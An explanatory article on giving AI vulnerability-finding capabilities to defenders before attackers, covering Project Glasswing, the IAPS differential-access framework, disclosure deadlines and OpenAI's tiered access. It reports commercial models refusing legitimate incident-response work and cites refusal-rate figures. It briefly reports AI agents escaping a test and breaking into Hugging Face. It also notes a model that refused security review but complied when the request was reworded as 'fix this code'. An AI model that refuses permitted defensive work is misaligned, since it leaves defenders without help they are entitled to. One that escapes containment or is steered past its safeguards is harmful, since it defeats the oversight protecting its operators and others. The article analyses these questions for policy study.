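# Who gets access first as a test of how dangerous an AI capability is

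## What it means to judge a capability by who gets it first

Many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning the same skill can be used to protect something or to attack it. In computer security, for example, an AI system that finds mistakes an intruder could exploit in a program's code helps the company that wrote the program, and it helps the intruder about as much. Some researchers and AI developers therefore judge the danger of such a capability partly by whether defenders can use it before attackers can, and how long that head start lasts.

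Suppose that an AI that finds software flaws reaches software makers in January and criminals in September. The makers run it on their own products, find several hundred serious flaws and send out corrected versions, which most customers install by the summer. When the criminals run the same AI on the same products, they find whatever the makers missed, plus the old flaws on machines that nobody updated. Some people will still lose money or data. If the criminals get the AI in January and the makers get it in September, the criminals start with the whole list of flaws and the makers with none of it. The makers learn of each flaw from a break-in and work back from the damage to the cause, while the criminals move on to the next flaw. In September the makers begin the same clean-up, but the criminals still have whatever data they copied in the spring.

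The two cases differ in the harm that people suffer before most of the mistakes in the code are gone. The AI and the mistakes are the same in both cases, and the end point may be much the same too, since eventually everyone has the tool and few of the mistakes remain.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to give defenders a dangerous capability before attackers had it. Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. As *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, the company gave the model to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not release it to the public. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Five months later,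 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the chosen defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released a similarly capable model that anyone could download. These are the developer's figures about its own programme, and the vulnerabilities found may not all have been fixed.

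### The test and its two strengths

Under this test, a capability lowers risk if defenders have access to it long enough before attackers do to put protection in place. Access means being able to use the capability in practice, so the first group with access may not be the one that built it. The head start is the time between a given defender gaining access and attackers gaining an equivalent capability. Conversion time is how long defenders need, once they have access, to put protection in place.

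Protection is in place before attackers arrive only if the head start is longer than the conversion time; otherwise, they arrive during the repairs. Conversion includes finding the flaw, confirming that it is real, writing a correction, checking that the correction breaks nothing else, and getting it onto the machines that need it. Tim Willis of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, writes that a flaw is fixed for the user only once the user has downloaded and installed the update (Willis, 2025).

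Both durations vary by defender. A browser maker whose product updates itself overnight may need only days. A power station operator, who cannot shut the plant down for every software fix, may need much longer. The same AI release can therefore pass the test for browsers and fail it for power stations, and a general verdict that "defenders got it first" does not show which defenders had enough time.

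To pass this test, a release must lower risk compared with never having built the AI, not just compared with criminals getting it first. With a long enough lead, defenders can fix flaws that human experts had missed for decades, making the software safer than it would have been without the AI. If the lead is too short, defenders are probably still better off than if criminals had gotten access first, but they may be worse off than before the AI existed, in which case the release fails the test.

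People who say the order of access matters can be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that, for the same capability and the same systems, there is less damage if defenders get access before attackers. This is hard to dispute for software flaws. The strong claim is that order matters more than how powerful the capability is, how many people end up with it, or how well the systems were built. One can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one. Suppose defenders get the flaw-finder a year before attackers, but most hospitals are still running old versions of their software when the year ends. Early access helps the few who can act on it, but most of the harm depends on how slowly hospitals update.

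A developer who accepts only the weak claim will treat a list of early users as one precaution among several, but one who accepts the strong claim could in principle release almost anything if the right people get it far enough ahead of everyone else.

### Using a model and having a model

How a head start ends depends on whether people can only use a model or have their own copy. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and run or modify the model, and nobody can recall it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) contrasts Zhipu's model, whose weights are public, with Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights users never receive.

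Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, set out the reasoning behind this distinction in *Structured Access* (2022). He observes that an AI model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can monitor how people use the service, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. The developer can do none of this to someone who has the file, and that person can also retrain the model to remove the restraints the developer built in.

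Having a model's weights does not guarantee being able to use them. Running the model requires suitable computers, and a small clinic that could download an open-weight model tonight may have no one on staff who can run it. First access therefore depends on who can use the capability first. A defender's head start can end when the developer opens the service to everyone, attackers get past the checks, a thief copies the weights, or a rival publishes an equivalent model. The developer can remove attackers who only got past the checks, but once attackers have the weights of a capable model, the head start is permanently lost.

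### Roles that one actor can combine

Defender, attacker and vetted institution are roles. A defender works to protect a system, and may be the company that makes it, a volunteer who maintains a free software project, someone who runs a hospital's network, or an outside researcher who reports a flaw to people who can fix it. An attacker tries to enter or disrupt a system without its owner's permission. A vetted institution is an organisation that a developer or government has checked before giving it capabilities or relaxed safeguards that the public does not get. This arrangement is usually called trusted access.

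OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists vetted institutions that have received the company's cyber models, including a NATO agency, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA used the models defensively, to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run. Fixes for all four are now public.

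Vetting establishes who a user is, but not whether they will use a capability for attack or defense. Many governments have one office that protects their own networks and another that breaks into other people's. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. Whether a government that does both counts as a defender depends on whose systems are at stake, so its allies and rivals would give different answers. Private firms also mix attack and defense. Anthropic expected its partners to use the model for penetration testing, in which testers follow the same steps as an attacker, but with the owner's permission, to find a system's weak points.

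### Flaws, patches and the 90-day convention

In computer security, a vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its maker never intended. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is the correction that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. An n-day is an already disclosed or patched vulnerability that remains open on systems whose owners have not updated them.

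N-days matter because attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to work out what was wrong. In October 2026 security firms disclosed critical flaws that they had found with the help of AI in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites. Attempts to break in then surged into the millions, according to figures from the web security firm Cloudflare reported in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Nobody has shown that those attempts used AI, but they show how quickly attackers can try to exploit a flaw that defenders have found, wherever the patch has not yet been installed.

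A researcher who finds a zero-day in someone else's software has to decide when to publish it. Publishing at once helps attackers, but keeping quiet gives the maker little reason to hurry. For years the usual compromise was to tell the maker privately and publish the details after 90 days. Project Zero (2019) explained that it set a deadline partly because attackers regularly turn out to know about a bug already, so silence protects users less than it seems to. From 2021 the team's *90+30 policy* allowed extra time for users to install the patch. If a maker released a patch on day 47, the details came out on day 77; if there was no patch by day 90, they normally came out that day.

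The comparison of head start with conversion time also applies on a small scale when a researcher gives the maker a 90-day lead on a flaw. The lead helps only if nobody with bad intentions finds the same flaw in the meantime. Security researchers call independent discovery by a second party "rediscovery".

In November 2026 two large finders of software flaws concluded that their lead over attackers had shortened. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, said language models had made it more likely that several parties would find the same bug. They had also made it so much faster to turn a patch into an exploit that assuming no delay is now a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of attackers. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed before publishing. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027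 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later and set windows of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reports more rediscovery of flaws as models improve, but gives no rate. It makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and other software that can't be fixed that fast.

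A shorter deadline helps only if software makers speed up their repairs to meet it, and they may not. Makers warned Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, so Silvanovich spread the change over more than a year. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins is more pessimistic, predicting in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that the people who maintain software "are just going to burn out and give up".

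### Where the idea came from

The concern with order is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. In *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that some people will probably evade a ban on a profitable technology, but that we can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what sequence. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack, because a secret that many share is very hard to contain.

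Most of this concerns the order of different technologies, such as vaccines ahead of biological weapons. A flaw-finding AI poses a narrower problem, because the same technology serves defence or attack depending on who uses it. Bostrom briefly addressed that case, writing that an advance helping offence and defence equally is neutral for security unless it comes from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case it helps by adding to their lead over potential enemies. That exception depends on who counts as responsible and who does the identifying, both of which are hard to decide.

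OpenAI tried out this idea in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk, according to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). It then published the model in four sizes, from 124 million parameters in February to the full 1.5 billion nine months later. It called this staged release. Meanwhile, it gave research partners early access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names four partners, including a centre on terrorism that studied how extremists might exploit the model and a university group that worked on detecting its output. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described the staging as an attempt to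 gain time to prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

The GPT-2 release settles little about whether the test works. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, but cautioned that they could not see what states or skilled criminal groups were doing. It was also never clear what complete protection would have involved, since no software patch can stop people from believing what they read. The episode did show that a planned head start can end early. Before the nine months were up, students at Brown University had published a similar model. A student in Munich had also built one, but decided not to release it after talking to other researchers. Three years later, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*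 (2023).

Shevlane argued that when developers try to manage risk by publishing some things and withholding others, no amount of published know-how allows the good uses and prevents the bad ones. Microsoft researchers, for instance, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Shevlane proposed structured access instead, a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with the system and from modifying or copying it to escape the controls. An early example he gave was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an online service.

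Shevlane aimed to prevent harmful uses, not to give anyone a head start. But a developer who can decide who uses a model, and can change that decision later, can also decide who uses it first. The term "differential access", which dates from 2025, covers that further step of shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

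## The case for giving defenders access first

Giving a capability to selected defenders first lowers the total risk if the capability is dual-use, attackers will eventually get it whatever its first developer does, and defenders who get it early can remove weaknesses before then. Anthropic argued along these lines when it announced Mythos Preview. A year earlier, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a similar argument in the report that introduced the term "differential access".

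### The premises and who disputes them

The order of access matters mainly because the capability is dual-use. A developer could withhold a capability that helped only attackers and give everyone access to one that helped only defenders. Finding software flaws helps both, which is why Anthropic could describe the same model as a threat to the world's software and a means of repairing it. Some other security work mostly helps defenders because it needs source code or network records that outsiders don't have, so a developer may not need to restrict access to that kind of help.

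There is more evidence for the claim that the capability will spread. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* forecast that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* reports that OpenAI came close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks of the Mythos announcement. It adds that criminals or foreign states could steal a model's weights, or train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers (distillation).

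The case for giving defenders access first assumes that the capability is certain to spread, but slowly. If it never spread, its developer could withhold it and defenders would have no reason to hurry. Almost no defender could use the lead if the capability spread within a week. People who study how long AI leads last, or how long governments kept earlier technologies to themselves, are testing this premise.

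The premise that defenders can remove weaknesses in time is the hardest to establish, because it depends on several steps and the shortfalls at each step compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early users find 60% of the flaws that attackers would later find with the same model, and patches for those flaws reach 70% of the affected machines in time. The early users have then closed 42% of the openings (70% of 60%), leaving attackers the other 58%. Critics of the premise doubt that software owners install patches fast enough, or point out that new code brings new flaws. The premise looks even weaker in biology, where nobody can distribute a defense against a new virus overnight.

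Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish that access should be selective, because everyone could get the capability on the same day. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* argues that attackers may adopt it faster, since they face fewer regulations and operational constraints. A hospital has to check that a new tool won't interrupt patient care before using it, while a criminal can try it immediately. A simultaneous release could therefore let attackers use the capability first.

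Another option is to give nobody the capability. The IAPS researchers warn that this creates an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get an equivalent tool elsewhere and defenders have no experience with it.

Selective access also depends on a developer being able to recognise defenders, and on the ones it picks protecting everyone else. Sceptics of vetting argue that developers cannot reliably tell defenders from attackers, and advocates of wide access that a few selected defenders cannot do enough. People who accept only the weak claim about the order of access can agree with the whole argument and still think other measures matter more.

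### How the IAPS framework decides who gets what

In *Asymmetry by Design* (IAPS, May 2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues criticize AI developers for usually deciding whether to release a cyber capability by asking how people could misuse it, without also asking whether important defenders could safely use it. They propose that a developer measure what the model can do, decide what it wants defenders to achieve, choose the defenders, and then decide how tightly to restrict access.

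The framework has three approaches, which shade into one another as capability rises:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and encourages defenders to adopt them with early access or financial help.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who its users are and gives trusted ones more than it gives the public, often in tiers.
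- **Deny by Default** is for the highest-risk capabilities, such as a model that would let a criminal gang operate like a state's hacking unit. Only a few defenders get access, under close monitoring.

The report measures capability on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (someone with several years' experience in security) to 6 (a well-funded state). A developer should use the model's highest score in any area of cybersecurity, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5. The score is a proxy for risk, which is much harder to estimate because it also depends on how many attackers there are, what the tool costs them and how much damage they could do.

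A model's score can change after release. Other companies can retrain the model or connect it to new tools, which may make it much better at attacks than when the developer tested it. Safeguards, by contrast, reduce what an ordinary user can get out of the model. If a downloadable model is already as good, restricting access keeps little from attackers, so the report leans towards promoting adoption.

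The researchers then sort defenders by criticality, meaning how much of society depends on them, and by maturity, meaning how secure they are and how ready they are to use AI. Keystone Defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, score high on both, and a fix from any of them reaches a vast number of customers. Low-Maturity Critical Actors, such as many water and power companies, are just as critical but lack the staff or the security to handle a powerful model. Force Multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are less critical but skilled, and can find flaws in software that many others use. The report puts the two critical groups first and the Force Multipliers second.

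This ranking can conflict with the report's advice to give advanced access only to defenders who meet basic security standards, and to ask for more maturity as models become more capable. A small water company may fail both tests even though it is in one of the two highest-priority groups. Under Deny by Default, it would mostly have to rely on its suppliers for protection. The report also suggests that the developer or a government could run the model and carry out simulated attacks as a service, so the water company would get a list of its weak points without needing access to the model.

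### Why restricting access is only half of it

Two of the researchers, Ee and Kraprayoon, returned to the idea in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), after a developer had tried something like it. They explain that "differential" refers to the gap between attackers and defenders, which a developer can widen both by keeping a capability from attackers and by helping defenders use it. They think developers have concentrated on restriction, which provides time but no plan for using it.

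Restricted access has been compared to a pandemic lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Some researchers call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. That time could be wasted in the same way if defenders don't use it to prepare.

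The two researchers want a government-backed programme with three parts. The first is triage, which means working out which defenders need help first. The second is translation, which means turning a general model into a tool that a particular defender can safely run. One US health agency is already spending more than $40 million on this for hospitals, where one team is building digital copies of hospital systems so that nobody has to test patches on the real ones. The third is distribution, which could include sending engineers to work inside organisations that can't afford to hire their own. All of this is much more expensive than drawing up a list of approved users, and an AI company can do little of it.

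Ee and Kraprayoon also concede that restriction has drawbacks. It delays useful products, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes a developer's claims hard for outsiders to check. The last drawback affects the case for restriction, because the evidence that a model is dangerous enough to restrict comes largely from the company restricting it.

### Project Glasswing

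Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the fullest trial of the argument so far. It began on 7 April 2026 with 12 named organisations: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. Several of the named organisations are on IAPS's list of Keystone Defenders. The 2025 report had proposed nearly the same arrangement, a "rapid response force" of such companies working with an AI developer to find and patch flaws.

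Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent the model and $125 per million it produced, prices that would soon exhaust a volunteer project's budget. The company also gave $4 million to organisations that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

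On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them by how much damage an attack could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's ENISA were among those admitted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. This second group was closer to what Ee and Kraprayoon wanted, but even 200 members is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools.

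Anthropic has described Glasswing's purpose in two ways. In April it called the project a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders, and in June it hoped for a permanent one. In August, though, it said the project had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached attackers.

A temporary advantage and a lasting one are different goals, and the argument for early access directly supports only the temporary one. If the capability is bound to spread, a lasting advantage would have to come from what defenders do before then, such as removing old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, or rewriting old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistake. Partners have reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, but that count doesn't show whether the advantage will last.

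The UK's AI Security Institute describes the benefit more modestly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, called the gap between closed and open-weight models "a preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. The institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months. Everyone else can use that time to improve their ordinary security, but without the best tools.

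Access to a closed model can also stop without warning. Over the summer, the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. The suspension deprived defenders of a tool but did not affect attackers who had never depended on Anthropic.

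### From a partner list to three tiers

In August Anthropic began offering defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can instruct the model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch can't also ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product, and began working with security companies to build the model into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. It also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Sharing results this way is close to the IAPS idea of testing as a service, and is probably the most realistic way for a small utility to benefit from a model it could not safely run.

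On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The programme originally gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the company's less restricted models. Members of every tier can now use the Mythos models, and the tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. The public can still use Anthropic's general models to review code, fix known flaws and look for new ones in their own software. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood in early December.

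| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Also attacking systems with the owner's permission, and writing exploits | Also testing critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
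| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of professional testing, such as an accreditation, staff certificates or past reports | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | A second login step, and access keys that change every seven days | Also logins that resist phishing, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks | Also a single company login, and malware protection on managed devices |
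| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None, because Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

The security controls exist because a criminal who steals a member's login also gets the member's privileges. From 15 December, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer accepts long-lived access keys. Anthropic normally logs members' activity to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, the mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

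Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. A power company that wants to investigate a break-in belongs in Defense Access, while a team authorised to test the grid's controls by attacking them may need Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier and did not need a new review for the models they already had. In October Anthropic said it was more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on or use it for something else. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access.

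Anthropic tested how much the tiers change what a user can do, using ten simulated cyber operations with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 5.5. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, the lowest tier, they stopped 46, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Protection in the Red Team tier therefore depends much more on Anthropic having approved the right people and on its noticing misuse afterwards.

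In IAPS terms, Anthropic went from something like Deny by Default in April to Manage Access in October, even though its models became more capable in between. The framework allows for this if safeguards have improved enough to limit what most users can do. Anthropic now sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strict safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.2, with looser ones.

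A member's head start depended on when it joined. Zhipu's open-weight model was public by September, so the April partners had about five months with Mythos Preview before attackers could download something comparable, and the organisations admitted in June had about three. A security team that joined in October had no head start over attackers using Zhipu's model, so any lead it had came from what Anthropic's newer models could do that Zhipu's could not.

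## The case for wide access instead of a chosen few

The argument for wide access starts from the fact that almost every organisation that runs computers has to defend them, but a developer can give only a small share of those organisations early access. A regional hospital without early access gets whatever patches its software suppliers produce, but otherwise has the same tools as before. Meanwhile, attackers can use the best open-weight model they can find without applying for access.

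People who favour a short list can fairly answer that a hospital left off it still benefits when someone else uses the model. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used one of its cyber models to find a serious flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google fixed the flaw, and the fix protects every hospital that keeps Chrome up to date.

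But shared software is only part of what an organisation has to protect. The hospital may run a booking system that a contractor wrote ten years ago and that nobody at Google will ever look at. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through two weaknesses in the company's own system for processing datasets. A browser maker checking its own product would probably not have found either weakness.

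### Verified users, the public, or anyone with a computer

People who want wider access disagree about how wide it should be. OpenAI favours verified access for very large numbers of people. Users must still prove who they are and what work they do, but the developer doesn't reserve places for the organisations it considers most important.

Others want the capability released quickly to everyone in ordinary products, with no need to apply. Much security work is done during ordinary programming by people who would never think of joining a programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI does some of this too. It credits its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws, and it has offered free scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects.

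A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it is to separate security work from ordinary programming. US Commerce Department export controls had made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and its general model, Fable 5. Goniomma's *Banned for fixing bugs* (2026), an unsigned news digest and so a weak source, reports that the security researcher Katie Moussouris had read the unpublished paper that prompted the export-control order. In the paper's tests, Fable refused to review some code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". More than 100 security experts signed an open letter calling the order dangerous and pointing out that several other models, some from rival companies, gave the same results.

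The letter was about one order, and its signers may not want every future model released at once. Their point about rival models also depends on timing, and it would have been much weaker in April, when Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was well ahead of what the public could use.

Supporters of open weights want defenders to have a model that no company or government can take away. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to a company notice reproduced by Willison (2026). A security team that relied on it went without it for almost three weeks, while a team running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. Open weights can't give defenders a head start, because attackers get the same model on the same day. But they can put excluded defenders on equal terms with attackers, which may still be better than their previous position.

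### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time, alongside the programme. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions from the safeguards, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. The company also promised $10 million in credits.

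OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company checks the user as well as the request. Someone who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be planning to repair the code or to attack a company that runs it. OpenAI also said it wanted its best tools to reach defenders first, because other capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. So OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that the order of access matters, but differed over how many defenders should be in the first group and who should choose them.

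On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse fewer security requests. The new model could also look for flaws in a finished program without seeing the source code, which helps defenders check software that other companies wrote. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate over time.

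Comparing OpenAI's thousands of users with Glasswing's few dozen members exaggerates the gap between the two companies. Most of those users were getting fewer refusals from models OpenAI already sold. GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went only to the highest tiers, starting with a limited group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days later, gave a more exact version of the policy, in which capabilities should reach defenders broadly but access should grow with trust.

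OpenAI followed with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported a more permissive version in June. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra would reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capability. On 10 August the company reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security.

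GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built from Astra and released on 5 November, did get a Critical rating. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Independent checks of these results are limited so far. OpenAI gave the model to selected Daybreak Red customers first and said the other approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks.

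The table shows what OpenAI offered at the end of November.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Reviewing and patching code | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking patches | Authorised attacks on systems, controlled research into flaws |
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Organisations only |
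| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models | Also GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

A Blue user who works for an organisation with Red approval can also get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models. Governments can apply through a separate form.

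### What refusals cost defenders

Verification is meant to help defenders whose requests trigger safeguards because attackers could make the same ones. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A company's security team may want the exploit to check that a patch it has installed stops the attack, but an attacker looking for unpatched websites could send exactly the same request. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 flagged the request as a possible security risk and suggested that the user apply for trusted access.

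Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI has published test results showing how often its own models carried out advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, carried out 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers could use, carried out 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for vetted professionals, carried out only 57.3%, and researchers had complained that it kept refusing their requests.

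These are the requests most useful to attackers, so the 2.0% doesn't show how often Daybreak Blue refuses everyday defensive work. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for that. In one of the company's examples, a user asked for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, but Daybreak Blue refused. A professional tester might well need such a program, but a criminal could also use it to steal people's accounts.

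The tiers differed mostly in what they allowed users to do. On one of OpenAI's exploit-writing tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised model under the standard limits, and it also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws. So a defender with Blue access had a model about as skilled as the one Red customers used, but couldn't get it to do the most sensitive work.

The best-documented case of refusals hindering a defender is the Hugging Face break-in. The company wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, which meant sending the model real attack commands and exploit code. Commercial models blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, and did in hours what would usually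 take days. No stolen passwords or attack data left the company's own machines during the analysis, which would have been an advantage even if the commercial models had accepted the requests.

In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part" of the work. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible for the break-in, confirmed in its own account that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies' security teams made contact.

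Hugging Face's disclosure didn't estimate how much time it lost to the refusals, so the case shows that safeguards obstructed a defender, but not that they made the damage worse. The company also has a reason to publicise an open model's success, because its business depends on people sharing such models. But it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

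Trusted access might have prevented the problem if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. The company did not say in its disclosure whether it had applied to any such programme. Applying during the attack would have helped little, because the break-in lasted only from 9 to 13 July and Anthropic now aims to decide within two days even for its lowest tier. Running a model in-house also has limits. One reader commented under the disclosure that Hugging Face has powerful computers to spare when it is attacked, and wondered what smaller victims were supposed to do.

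### Whether wide access uses up the lead

People who want defenders to go first mainly object that wide access shortens every defender's head start, because each new account is one more that a criminal might steal or open under a false identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with an attacker in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account that year is then about 18% with 200 accounts and over 99% with 5,000.

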